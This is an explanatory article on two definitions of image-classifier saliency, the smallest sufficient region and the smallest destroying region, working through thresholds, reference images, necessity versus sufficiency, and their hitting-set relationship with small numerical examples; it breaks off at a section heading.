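# Smallest sufficient region and smallest destroying region: two definitions of image saliency

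## Background: classifiers, saliency maps and the removal of image parts

A saliency map is a heat map over a photograph that marks the parts an image classifier used to label it. The smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region are two definitions of what such a map should mark. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) named the two regions in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. Both definitions rely on replacing part of the photograph, running the classifier again, and reading the new probability of the label.

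### What a classifier outputs

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds one number for brightness or three for red, green and blue. An image classifier takes the whole grid and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. Much of the research on saliency uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a neural network on 1.2 million of these photographs, in 1,000 classes. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights in such a network until its outputs fit the labels, without anyone writing a rule for a class such as "beagle". A human reader can learn very little from the weights alone.

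The network's raw outputs, its logits, can be any real numbers. A last step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. For example, a classifier with three classes might compute logits of 4 for "seal", 2 for "sea lion" and 0 for "rock" for a photograph. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, here "seal", and that probability, 0.867, is its confidence in the prediction.

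Softmax outputs have the mathematical form of a probability distribution, but they do not necessarily match the true chances (*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, 2026). A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that older networks tend to be overconfident, while several newer ones are underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a newer network with 86.2% accuracy, had an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 3.8 points for an older Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy.

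In the definitions of saliency regions, a prediction is confident if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, though it may still be wrong. An underconfident network probably needs more visual evidence to reach 0.9 than an overconfident one does, which matters when comparing region sizes across networks.

### What a saliency map claims to show

Accuracy alone does not show which parts of an image a classifier uses. Dabkowski and Gal describe a dataset in which only the polar bear photographs contain snow. A classifier could label every polar bear in it correctly by detecting the snow and ignoring the bear. A saliency map for the class "polar bear" should expose this shortcut by highlighting the snow instead of the animal.

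Such a map is specific to one image and one class. It assigns a number to each pixel, and readers take a high number to mean that the pixel mattered to the result, but there is much less agreement on what it means for a pixel to matter. Dabkowski and Gal describe a saliency map as a summary of where the classifier "looks" and concede that saliency is hard to define. Eight years later, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, still saw no consensus on what makes an explanation correct, and noted that popular methods produce inconsistent maps for the same model and input. Without a definition, there is no way to tell whether two different maps contradict each other or, if they do, which one is wrong.

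### Gradient maps and the linear classifier

In one of the earliest methods, Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of the class score (in their case, the logit) with respect to every pixel of an image. A derivative of 3 means that brightening the pixel by a tiny amount raises the score by three times that amount. Their map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map, so the method is very fast. They interpreted high values as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

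They motivated the method with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. The derivatives of such a classifier are its weights, and it seems natural to think of a pixel with a large weight as important. Vedaldi returned to this example with Ruth Fong in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). They objected that the derivative of a linear classifier is the same for every image, so it cannot measure what is salient in any particular one.

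A classifier with three pixels and a constant of zero is enough to see this. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Pixel | Weight | Gradient map, any photograph | Brightness in photograph 1 | Weight × brightness | Brightness in photograph 2 | Weight × brightness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

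Photograph 1 scores 2.2, and pixel 1 supplies all of the positive part. Photograph 2 scores −0.5, and the same pixel is black and adds nothing. The gradient map is the same for both photographs and ranks pixel 1 highest. The map correctly describes the classifier but contains no information about either photograph.

A neural network's derivative does change from image to image, and Fong and Vedaldi grant that this reduces the problem. But they think some of the problem remains and can explain why gradient maps are rather diffuse, with strong responses where the image has no obvious content.

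The slope at a pixel can also misrepresent how much the classifier relies on that pixel for reasons unrelated to linearity. Where the score has levelled off, the slope is close to zero even at pixels that the classifier needs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this saturation among the failures that arise when people use a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for. Conversely, a small change to a pixel may change the output strongly even though the classifier could do without that pixel, because the same information is present elsewhere in the image. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) conclude from such cases that sensitivity and sufficiency are different concepts and that gradient methods measure only sensitivity.

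Fong and Vedaldi argued that the meaning of an explanation depends on the meaning of the changes made to the input, but gradient maps allow arbitrary small changes. For saliency they proposed deletion, so they multiplied each pixel by a factor that starts at 1 and took the derivative with respect to that factor. In the linear case, this derivative is the pixel's weight times its brightness. For pixel 1, it is 2.7 in photograph 1 and 0 in photograph 2, as desired.

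Taimeskhanov and Garreau give some support for this product. They consider methods that assign values to pixels under three conditions. The values add up to the difference in score between the image and a baseline image, pixels that never affect the output get zero, and the values for two models add when the models are added. On a linear classifier, every such method must give each pixel its weight times its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, this is weight times brightness, but with a white one, pixel 1 of photograph 2 gets 3 × (0 − 1) = −3 instead of 0. So even for the simplest classifier, a pixel's contribution is defined only relative to a chosen baseline.

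### Masks and reference images

A derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes to a neural network's input. To learn what happens when a whole region is missing, one has to remove the region and run the network again. But most models need a value for every input to make a prediction, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Explaining by Removing*, so one cannot just leave pixels out. The paper identifies 26 explanation methods that simulate removal instead. Those designed for images generally overwrite the unwanted pixels.

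Call the original image X. The mask M is an array of the same size that holds a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, namely how much of that pixel to keep. The reference image A supplies the replacement. The edited image E is then

E = X·M + A·(1 − M)

where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the reference image has 120 at the same place. With M = 1 the pixel stays at 200, and with M = 0 it becomes 120. With M = 0.25 it becomes 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140, a quarter original and three quarters replacement. A mask of zeros and ones cuts a region out cleanly. The values in between let a computer adjust a mask by small steps when it searches for a good one.

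Researchers have tried many choices for A. Fong and Vedaldi used an average colour, random noise and blur. For the blur, they varied its strength from pixel to pixel instead of mixing two images. Dabkowski and Gal switched at random between a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and a random colour with added noise. Other researchers fill the gap using a generative model, a program that generates plausible pixels to fit the surroundings. Trędowicz and colleagues, who apply masks of this kind to current networks, combine a blurred copy with a second copy that they warp, flip and recolour. None of these replacements is neutral, because the classifier processes them like any other image content.

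### The score of a region

A region S is any set of pixels or patches of an image X. It may consist of separate pieces, and *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) also uses the word this way. For a fixed classifier, class c and reference image A, the score of the region, v(S), is the classifier's probability for c when only S is visible and A replaces the rest of X. To compute v(S), we set the mask to 1 inside S and to 0 outside, form the edited image E, and run the classifier on E.

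When S is the whole image, v(S) is the classifier's confidence on the original photograph. When S is empty, v(S) is the probability of class c for the reference image alone, which is ideally low but not necessarily zero. The same function covers removal, because hiding S means showing everything except S. For example, a photograph of a seal might score 0.97 in full, 0.92 when only the face is visible, and 0.60 when only the face is hidden. The last two scores come from different edited images, and knowing one is generally not enough to calculate the other.

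Covert and colleagues define removal in much the same way, with a function that assigns a value to every subset of the input. They also require that the hidden pixels have no influence on the result. Blurring does not meet this requirement because a blurred patch still depends on the original pixels, and they note that large smooth objects such as mountains remain visible after blurring. A score computed with blur therefore depends on both S and whatever information the blur preserves from the rest of the image.

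Because of the softmax, v can rise for one class when only the logits of other classes fall. In the three-class example, suppose that hiding a second animal lowers the logit for "sea lion" from 2 to 0 and leaves the logit for "seal" at 4. The probability of "seal" rises from 0.867 to 0.965, although the evidence for a seal has not changed. To avoid this effect, Simonyan and colleagues used logits rather than probabilities when they generated images to maximise a class. Region-based definitions use probabilities despite the effect, because they concern confident classification and confidence is a probability.

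### Two groups in the spring of 2017

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had already hidden fixed regions of an image and recorded how far the class score fell. In 2014 Bolei Zhou and colleagues removed patches from images one by one, trying to preserve the score, until only the salient parts were left. Dabkowski and Gal found the resulting maps easy to interpret but far too slow to compute for real-time use. Fong and Vedaldi, at Oxford, regarded these techniques as approximate and wanted to account for the joint effect of removing several regions.

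Fong and Vedaldi's April 2017 paper, presented at that year's International Conference on Computer Vision, describes two "games". The goal of the deletion game is to find the smallest part of the image whose deletion makes the class score drop significantly, while the goal of the preservation game is to find the smallest part that must be kept for the score to stay high. Most of their experiments concern deletion.

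Dabkowski and Gal, at Cambridge, followed in May with a paper that they describe as parallel work and that appeared at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December. They mainly wanted speed, so they trained a second network to produce a mask in one pass, where the Oxford method needed hundreds of steps for each image. They first set out what a good mask should achieve in two short definitions, the smallest sufficient region (SSR) and the smallest destroying region (SDR), and credited Fong and Vedaldi with similar concepts. The abbreviations have lasted better than the full names. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* expands them as smallest "supporting" and smallest "deletion" region, and describes them in terms of maximising or minimising the score, where the Cambridge paper refers to a confident classification.

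The original paper defines the smallest sufficient region (SSR) roughly as the smallest region of the image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region (SDR) roughly as the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification.

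## What "sufficient" and "destroying" mean exactly

Dabkowski and Gal illustrate the two regions with a photograph of seals. The SSR is a tiny part of the photograph that shows only one seal, including bits of its whiskered face. Even a person would find it hard to recognise the animal from this, but the classifier labels it "seal" with over 90% confidence. The SDR is much larger, and replacing it removes nearly all signs of seals from the photograph. They found both regions with Fong and Vedaldi's search method, which is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible regions.

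The one-line definitions don't specify how confident the classifier has to be, whether there can be more than one such region, or what should replace the missing pixels. Later papers differ on these points, and the differences can change the result for the same image and classifier.

### Two minimisation problems

Write |S| for the number of pixels in a region S, X∖S for everything in the image X except S, and t for the score at which a classification counts as confident. Then the definitions become:

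SSR: minimise |S| subject to v(S) ≥ t

SDR: minimise |S| subject to v(X∖S) < t

A region S is destroying exactly when the rest of the image, X∖S, is not sufficient, because both conditions compare v(X∖S) with t. This holds for any classifier, as long as both conditions use the same class, threshold and reference image. The SDR is therefore the complement of the largest region that is not sufficient.

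For example, suppose that a photograph consists of two halves of equal size with one seal in each, and that we may only hide whole halves. With t = 0.9 and some invented scores, there are four cases:

| Visible | Hidden | Score | Is the visible part sufficient? | Is the hidden part destroying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both halves | nothing | 0.97 | yes | no |
| left half | right half | 0.93 | yes | no |
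| right half | left half | 0.94 | yes | no |
| nothing | both halves | 0.01 | no | yes |

The last two columns always disagree, as they must. Either half is an SSR, while the SDR is the whole photograph.

One could also use two thresholds, such as at least 0.9 for sufficiency and less than 0.5 for destruction. If a region is destroying, the rest of the image is still not sufficient, but the converse no longer holds. For example, if the rest scores 0.7, it isn't sufficient, but the region isn't destroying.

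The two problems only make sense if the full photograph reaches the threshold and the reference image alone does not. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, discuss a photograph of a ladybug for which the network's confidence is only 0.46. At t = 0.9, the photograph would meet the condition for an SDR with nothing removed, so the SDR would be empty. The SSR is empty if the classifier assigns the class to the reference image alone, and Kelly and Chockler explicitly allow for this.

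An SSR can realistically be empty when a class stands for the absence of something. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) use classifiers that label brain scans as "tumour" or "no tumour". They consider sufficient regions less insightful for the negative label, because hiding parts of a scan is a way of locating a tumour and there is none to locate. A completely blank scan might well get the label "no tumour", which would make the SSR empty.

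### How much confidence is enough

Dabkowski and Gal do not attach a number to "confident". Besides a fixed threshold, there are at least two other rules in the literature.

Kelly and Chockler compare classes instead of scores. They call a region sufficient if the classifier's top class stays the same when everything else is hidden, and necessary if the top class changes when the region is hidden. This definition of sufficiency works for the ladybug at 0.46, but it sets almost no lower limit on confidence. With 1,000 classes, the top class can in principle have a probability barely above 0.001. In one of their examples, a network labels a photograph "washbasin" with confidence 0.6, and the sufficient region alone gets the same label with confidence 0.04. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses the same search program, ReX, also warns that the classifier's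 confidence on such regions is sometimes very low.

Kelly and Chockler found that regions with much lower confidence than the original image can make poor explanations. So they also require a region's confidence to be at least δ times the original, where the user chooses δ. With δ = 0.5, a region of the washbasin photograph would need a confidence of at least 0.3, which rules out the region with 0.04.

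*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2024) defines both terms by distances between model outputs. A set of features is ε-sufficient if the model's output with only those features differs from the original output by at most ε. It is ε-necessary if removing the features brings the output to within ε of a baseline, which is the average output when all features take reference values. A region can therefore fail the sufficiency test by scoring too far above the original output as well as too far below it. Another region of the washbasin photograph scores 0.757, while the full image scores 0.6. The region would fail for ε = 0.1 because the difference is 0.157, but the higher score would not disqualify it under a fixed threshold or the same-class rule.

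The rules can give different verdicts on the same scores. Take again a photograph of a seal that scores 0.97 in full, 0.92 when only the face is visible and 0.60 when we hide only the face, and suppose that the blank reference image scores 0.02. The face is sufficient under a threshold of 0.9, under the same-class rule, and under the distance rule with ε = 0.1. But the verdicts on its removal differ:

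- With a threshold of 0.9, the face is destroying, because 0.60 is below 0.9.
- Under the same-class rule, it isn't, because a class with a probability of 0.60 must still be the top class.
- Under the distance rule, it isn't either, because the score would have to fall to 0.12 or less.

Depending on the threshold, "destroying" can mean anything from a modest loss of confidence to the loss of all evidence for the class. Lowering the threshold for destruction can never shrink the SDR, since every region that meets the lower threshold also meets the higher one. Likewise, raising the threshold for sufficiency can never shrink the SSR, so the size of either region means little unless its threshold is given.

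*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* uses a single objective that combines the score and the size of the region, instead of a threshold. The score is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the class, and each pixel in the region adds a fixed penalty λ. The experiments mostly use λ = 0.001. At this value, adding a patch of 1,000 pixels to the visible region improves the objective only if it raises the log-odds by more than 1, for example by raising the probability from 0.50 to above 0.73. The class probability for the resulting region could be above or below 0.9.

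Bharti and colleagues fix the maximum number of features in advance, rather than the score, and look for the set within that limit that brings the model's output closest to the desired output. If the limit is too low, even the best set may be neither sufficient nor necessary for a given ε.

### Smallest or minimal, one or many

Kelly and Chockler, like Kelly and colleagues in the work on brain scans, require a sufficient region only to be minimal, not the smallest. Minimal means that no smaller region inside it is also sufficient. Suppose that a seal's face covers 500 pixels and suffices on its own. The flippers and tail cover 2,000 pixels and suffice together, but no part of them suffices alone. Then both regions are minimal, but only the face can be an SSR. A minimal region contains nothing superfluous, but it can be larger than the smallest region that the classifier needs.

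Minimality would be easy to check for a monotone classifier, whose score for the class never falls when more of the image becomes visible. If removing each part of the region separately always made it insufficient, no smaller region inside it could be sufficient. But image classifiers are not monotone, as Kelly and Chockler show with the ladybug. A small set of pixels is sufficient for "ladybug", but revealing 10 or 20 more pixels of the same photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changes the top class to "eft", a young newt. When the whole photograph is visible, the top class is "ladybug" again.

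Because of such reversals, a sufficient region can become insufficient when we remove any single pixel, yet still contain a much smaller sufficient region. A search that removes one pixel at a time might therefore stop before finding the smaller region.

The ladybug also shows that a region can be sufficient even when larger regions containing it are not. Bharti and colleagues therefore call a set ε-super sufficient if it and every larger set containing it are ε-sufficient. They define "super necessary" the same way for removal. The 2017 definitions have no such requirement, so an SSR can stop being sufficient when more of the image is added, as happens with the region in the ladybug photograph.

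The definitions don't guarantee a unique answer either. In the photograph with two seals, both halves are equally good SSRs, and a program that returns one region has to pick between them, perhaps arbitrarily. A map that marks only the left seal is then correct, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignores the right one. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, avoid this problem by returning every minimal set that passes a chosen threshold. This requires going through all subsets of the features, which they acknowledge isn't feasible for images unless one first reduces them to a small number of meaningful components.

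### Three meanings of "necessary"

Many papers call a destroying region "necessary", but they don't all mean the same thing. Kelly and Chockler mean that removing the whole region at once changes the class, which doesn't imply that the classifier needs each part of the region.

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines a single feature as necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, and relevant if it belongs to at least one. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier ignores its fourth input and returns 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. When all inputs are 1, the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The first three inputs are all relevant, but none is necessary, because each is missing from one of the sets. Still, setting any two of them to 0 changes the output.

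The same thing happens with the two seals. The left half is sufficient without the right half and vice versa, so no part belongs to every sufficient region, and neither half is necessary in the sense of Huang and colleagues. Yet the two seals together are the smallest destroying region (SDR). The score is still 0.94 without the left seal, but someone who sees both seals highlighted on a map of the SDR might wrongly conclude that the classifier needs it.

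Bharti and colleagues require that removing the region returns the output to the baseline. The two seals together meet this requirement, since hiding both leaves only the blank image. The seal's face in the earlier example does not, because hiding it only lowers the score to 0.60. That is no longer a confident classification at t = 0.9, but the rest of the photograph clearly still contains evidence for "seal".

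This third meaning is the right one for someone who wants to know whether a region contains all the evidence the classifier uses. Dabkowski and Gal seem to have had something like it in mind when they noted that the SDR in their photograph removes all the evidence for seals. But their definition requires less, because the classifier's confidence can disappear while much of the evidence remains in the image.

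### Every possible replacement or only one

So far, whether a region is sufficient or destroying has depended on the choice of a single reference image. Researchers in formal explainability, who use logical reasoning to derive explanations of classifiers, use definitions that don't depend on this choice. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes two of them.

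An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the class whatever values the other features take. Let κ be the function that assigns a class to each input, v the input to be explained (here a list of values, not a score), and c its class. The set S then has to satisfy

for all inputs x: if x_i = v_i for every i in S, then κ(x) = c.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features for which some change of values leads to a different class while all other features stay as they are:

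there is an input x such that x_i = v_i for every i outside S, and κ(x) ≠ c.

Marques-Silva applies the definitions to a short list of rules for deciding whether an animal is a dolphin. If it has gills, it isn't a dolphin. Otherwise, if it has many teeth, it is. Otherwise, if its length is 4, it isn't. Otherwise, it is. The example animal has no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5, so the rules classify it as a dolphin.

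The only abductive explanation consists of gills and length. An animal with no gills and a length of 5 is classified as a dolphin whatever its teeth and beak. Gills alone and length alone are the two contrastive explanations, because giving the animal gills or changing its length to 4 changes the class.

We can compare this with the method for images by choosing a reference animal and setting each hidden feature to that animal's value. All the reference animals in the table have few teeth and no beak.

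| Reference animal | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest destroying set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no gills, length 3 | empty | none |
| gills, length 3 | gills | gills |
| no gills, length 4 | length | length |
| gills, length 4 | gills and length | gills, or length |
| logical versions (all values) | gills and length | gills, or length |

The reference animal in the first row is itself classified as a dolphin, so the test finds no important features. With each of the next two, it finds one of the two features that matter. Only the reference animal with gills and a length of 4 reproduces the logical result, and it would be hard to know to choose it without already understanding the rules.

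If sufficiency means keeping the top class, the logical versions also limit the sizes of the regions. A set of pixels that guarantees the class for all values of the other pixels also guarantees it when those values come from a particular reference image, so the smallest abductive explanation is never smaller than the SSR. A region that changes the class when replaced with one reference image shows that some change to the region is enough, so the smallest contrastive explanation is never larger than the SDR.

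The relation between a region and the rest of the image also carries over. Changing the features in a set can change the class exactly when fixing all the other features doesn't guarantee the class, and a theorem extends this to how the minimal sets of the two kinds overlap. Marques-Silva also points out that fixing more features never undoes a guarantee, for any classifier. The problem with the ladybug therefore can't arise, and dropping one feature at a time is a valid test of minimality.

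Such strong guarantees are probably not useful for photographs. An abductive explanation must guarantee "seal" for all values of the other pixels, even if they show a large, sharp sea lion right next to the seal's face, so it would probably have to include much of the image. Contrastive explanations might instead be too small, because setting a few pixels to carefully chosen values could change the class even if their original content was irrelevant.

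Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, note that the existing definitions are suitable when features are independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not. Ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. Their proposed definitions take these constraints into account and can work with a sample of inputs, such as a dataset, instead of the whole input space.

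Some definitions fall between testing one replacement and testing all of them. Kelly and Chockler call a region sufficient for a set of replacements if it preserves the class with each one, and they prove that this is the same as an abductive explanation when the set includes every possible input. They see no natural way to extend the definition of necessary regions like this. Bharti and colleagues draw replacements at random from a distribution and average the outputs. This is more lenient, since the average can be 0.9 even if one replacement in ten gives a score of 0 and the rest give 1.

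### Probabilities of causation

When there are many possible replacements, we can ask how often a region is sufficient or destroying. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined such probabilities for causes in general, and Watson and colleagues connect them to explanations of classifiers. Let x be a possible cause and y an outcome, and let x′ and y′ stand for their absence.

- The probability of sufficiency is the probability that y would occur if we brought about x, given that in fact neither x nor y occurred.
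- The probability of necessity is the probability that y would not occur if we prevented x, given that in fact both occurred.

For an image, x could be the presence of the original content in region S, and y the label "seal". To estimate sufficiency, we would start from reference images that the classifier doesn't label "seal", paste S into each, and count how often the label becomes "seal". To estimate necessity, we would start from the original photograph, replace S in many ways, and count how often the label changes. With only one reference image, each probability is 0 or 1, and the estimates reduce to the tests for sufficient and destroying regions under the same-class rule.

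Watson and colleagues prove that Pearl's necessity is a kind of sufficiency, in which the absence of the cause is sufficient for the other outcome. For images, this means that a region is destroying if replacing it, while leaving the rest of the photograph in place, is sufficient to change the label.

Their own measure of necessity is different. It is the share of all cases with the outcome y in which the factor is present, and they compare it to the recall of a classifier, while sufficiency corresponds to precision. The four versions of the photograph with two seals show the difference, if we treat them as equally likely and take a score of at least 0.9 as the outcome "seal":

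- The left half is visible in two versions, and both count as "seal", so its sufficiency is 2/2 = 1.
- Three versions count as "seal", and the left half is visible in two of them, so its necessity according to Watson and colleagues is 2/3.
- Hiding the left half of the full photograph leaves a score of 0.94, so its necessity according to Pearl is 0.

The value is 2/3 because the right seal alone is also enough to produce the label. It would be 1 if the left half belonged to every sufficient region, which Huang and colleagues require of a necessary feature. Watson and colleagues also compute the measure for several factors together by counting the cases in which at least one of them is present. For the two halves together, the result is 1 because every version labeled "seal" shows at least one of the animals.

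## Why the two regions can disagree

Suppose a photograph consists of two patches and we may hide either, both or neither. If each patch alone is enough for a confident classification, as in the photograph with a seal in each half, the SSR has one patch and the SDR has two. The sizes swap if the classifier needs both patches. For example, one patch might show the head of a horse-like animal and the other its striped body. Suppose the score for "zebra" is 0.95 with both patches visible, 0.40 with only one and 0.01 with neither. At a threshold of 0.9, the SSR is the whole photograph and the SDR is one patch, because hiding either patch lowers the score to 0.40.

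The two seals are redundant evidence because the classifier needs only one of them, while the zebra's head and body are joint evidence because it needs both. Most photographs probably contain both kinds. For example, a classifier may need several features of a seal's face together, but it may not need that face at all if the photograph contains a second seal. Redundancy also occurs in real images, such as the brain scans with several haemorrhages that Bharti and colleagues studied.

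The SSR and the SDR cannot both be very large. Suppose an image has n patches and its SSR has s of them. Then no region of s − 1 patches is sufficient, so hiding any n − s + 1 patches prevents the classification. The SDR therefore has at most n − s + 1 patches, and the two sizes add up to at most n + 1. Both two-patch photographs reach this limit, which is 3 for them. If the SSR of a real photograph takes up 70% of the pixels, the SDR can take up at most 30% plus one pixel. The limit holds for every classifier, provided both regions use the same threshold and reference image and the blank image is not itself sufficient.

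### The threshold alone can change which region is larger

The two regions can also differ in size when the evidence is neither redundant nor joint. Suppose an image has five patches with weights of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1. A region's score is the total weight of its patches divided by 12, so the full image scores 1 and the blank image scores 0. Each patch adds the same amount whatever else is visible.

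A region is sufficient at a threshold of 9/12 if it has a weight of at least 9. It is destroying if it leaves less than 9 visible, which means that its own weight must be more than 3. Other thresholds work the same way:

| Threshold | Weight needed to be sufficient | Weight needed to be destroying | SSR | SDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9/12 = 0.75 | at least 9 | more than 3 | patches 1, 2 and 3 | patch 1 |
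| 6/12 = 0.50 | at least 6 | more than 6 | patches 1 and 2 | patches 1 and 2 |
| 3/12 = 0.25 | at least 3 | more than 9 | patch 1 | patches 1, 2 and 3 |

The image and the classifier are the same in every row, but the sizes of the SSR and SDR are (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). When the threshold is above half the total weight, every sufficient region is also destroying, so the SDR cannot be larger than the SSR. When the threshold is half the total weight or less, every destroying region is also sufficient, so the SSR cannot be larger than the SDR.

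A threshold of 0.9 might seem to be safely in the upper half, but this depends on the scale on which the evidence adds up. Suppose that patches add to the log-odds of the class rather than to its probability. Suppose also that the blank image has a probability of 0.01, or −4.6 in log-odds. The threshold of 0.9 corresponds to 2.2, so a sufficient region has to add at least 6.8. The requirement for a destroying region depends on the full photograph:

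- If the full photograph scores 0.97, its log-odds are 3.5, and a destroying region has to remove more than 1.3.
- If it scores 0.99999, its log-odds are 11.5, and a destroying region has to remove more than 9.3.

The SDR can't be larger than the SSR for the photograph that scores 0.97 and can't be smaller for the one that scores 0.99999, although most people would regard both scores as near certainty. So an SDR much larger than the SSR, like the one in Dabkowski and Gal's photograph of seals, doesn't prove that the evidence is redundant, even though we would expect redundant evidence to produce one.

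### One ranking for both regions

In the additive example, we can find each region by adding patches from heaviest to lightest until their total weight reaches the required amount. No smaller region can reach that amount, because the k heaviest patches have the largest total weight of any region with k patches.

The SSR and the SDR differ only in the weight they require, so the procedure takes both from the start of the same sorted list, and one contains the other. Other regions of the same size may also qualify, and for these the containment can fail. At a threshold of 6/12, patches 1 and 4 are also an SSR (5 + 1 = 6), and patches 1 and 3 are also an SDR (5 + 2 = 7), but neither pair contains the other.

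*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) gives a similar procedure for perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a cutoff. There, a sufficient set must guarantee the class for all values of the remaining inputs, so the procedure ranks inputs by how far changing each one could move the sum toward the other class. For weights of 3, −5 and −2 and inputs of 1, 0 and 1, the input with weight −5 comes first, because changing it from 0 to 1 would lower the sum by 5. The input with weight 3 comes next, because changing it to 0 would lower the sum by 3. The input with weight −2 comes last, because changing it to 0 would raise the sum. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) explains that a set can be tested by computing the range of sums the remaining inputs can produce and checking that the class is the same over the whole range.

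A saliency map also ranks pixels or patches. For an additive classifier, a single ranking can give both an SSR and an SDR at every threshold, each with its own cutoff. This no longer holds once patches can replace or depend on one another.

### Five patches in two groups

Suppose an image of a seal has five patches. Patches 1 and 2, which show the two halves of its face, are sufficient together. Patches 3, 4 and 5, which show its flippers and tail, are also sufficient together. A region that contains neither complete group is not sufficient.

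The SSR is {1, 2}. To destroy the classification, we have to break up both groups, and hiding one patch from each is enough. The face has two patches and the rest of the body has three, so there are six SDRs: {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}. Each is the same size as the SSR but shares only one patch with it.

No single ranking of the patches can give both regions. The SSR requires patches 1 and 2 to rank first, but an SDR requires the top two patches to come from different groups. So no additive weights can reproduce this classifier, which we can also check directly. The two groups divide the image between them and each reaches the threshold t, so the five weights must add up to at least 2t. But {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5} also divide the image between them and neither is sufficient, so the same weights must add up to less than 2t.

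The example also shows that the SSR doesn't determine the SDR. If the flippers and tail were no longer sufficient, the SSR would still be {1, 2}, but the SDR would shrink from two patches to one, because hiding either half of the face would be enough.

### Destroying means touching every sufficient region

In the five-patch image, a region is destroying exactly when it contains at least one patch of every sufficient region. This is true for all monotone classifiers, whose score never falls when more of the image becomes visible. A hitting set of a collection is a set that shares at least one element with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it does the same.

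To prove the general result, let D be any region of the image X, and use the same threshold and reference image throughout. The following statements are equivalent:

1. D is destroying.
2. X∖D is not sufficient.
3. No sufficient region lies inside X∖D.
4. Every sufficient region shares at least one patch with D.

Statements 1 and 2 are equivalent for every classifier, because both mean that v(X∖D) is below the threshold. Statement 2 implies 3 when the classifier is monotone. If a sufficient region lay inside X∖D, revealing the rest of X∖D could not lower the score, so X∖D would also be sufficient, which contradicts statement 2. Statement 3 implies 2 because X∖D lies inside itself. Statements 3 and 4 are equivalent because a region lies inside X∖D exactly when it shares no patch with D.

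The destroying regions are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the sufficient regions, and the minimal destroying regions are the minimal hitting sets. A region that hits every minimal sufficient region hits all the sufficient regions, because each of the others contains a minimal one.

The reverse also holds. The minimal sufficient regions are the minimal sets that intersect every destroying region. A region S is sufficient exactly when X∖S is not destroying. For a monotone classifier, hiding more of the image never raises the score, so X∖S is not destroying exactly when it contains no destroying region, which means every destroying region has a patch in S.

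We can check this on the five-patch image. A set that touches all six SDRs but leaves out patch 1 must include 3, 4 and 5 to touch {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 5}. The same is true if it leaves out patch 2. The minimal sets that touch all six are therefore {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, the two groups we started with.

For a monotone classifier, every sufficient region shares at least one patch with every destroying region. An SSR and an SDR may still mark mostly different parts of an image.

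The result also gives a lower limit for the size of the SDR. If an image has k disjoint sufficient regions, every destroying region must contain at least one patch from each, so the SDR has at least k patches. For example, if a photograph shows 20 seals and each is sufficient alone, the SDR has at least 20 patches, while the SSR may be a small part of one seal. The SDR can also be larger than this limit. If any two of three patches are sufficient, no two sufficient regions are disjoint, so the limit is 1, but the SDR has two patches. Likewise, if an image has k disjoint destroying regions, its SSR has at least k patches.

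Both consequences still hold if the threshold for destruction is lower than the one for sufficiency. Suppose a region is sufficient if it scores at least 0.9 on its own, and destroying if removing it lowers the score below 0.5. What remains after removing a destroying region scores below 0.5, so it isn't sufficient and, for a monotone classifier, can't contain a sufficient region. But removing a region that overlaps every sufficient region may lower the score only to 0.7, so that region may not be destroying, and the SDR may be larger than the smallest hitting set.

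### From faulty circuits to classifiers

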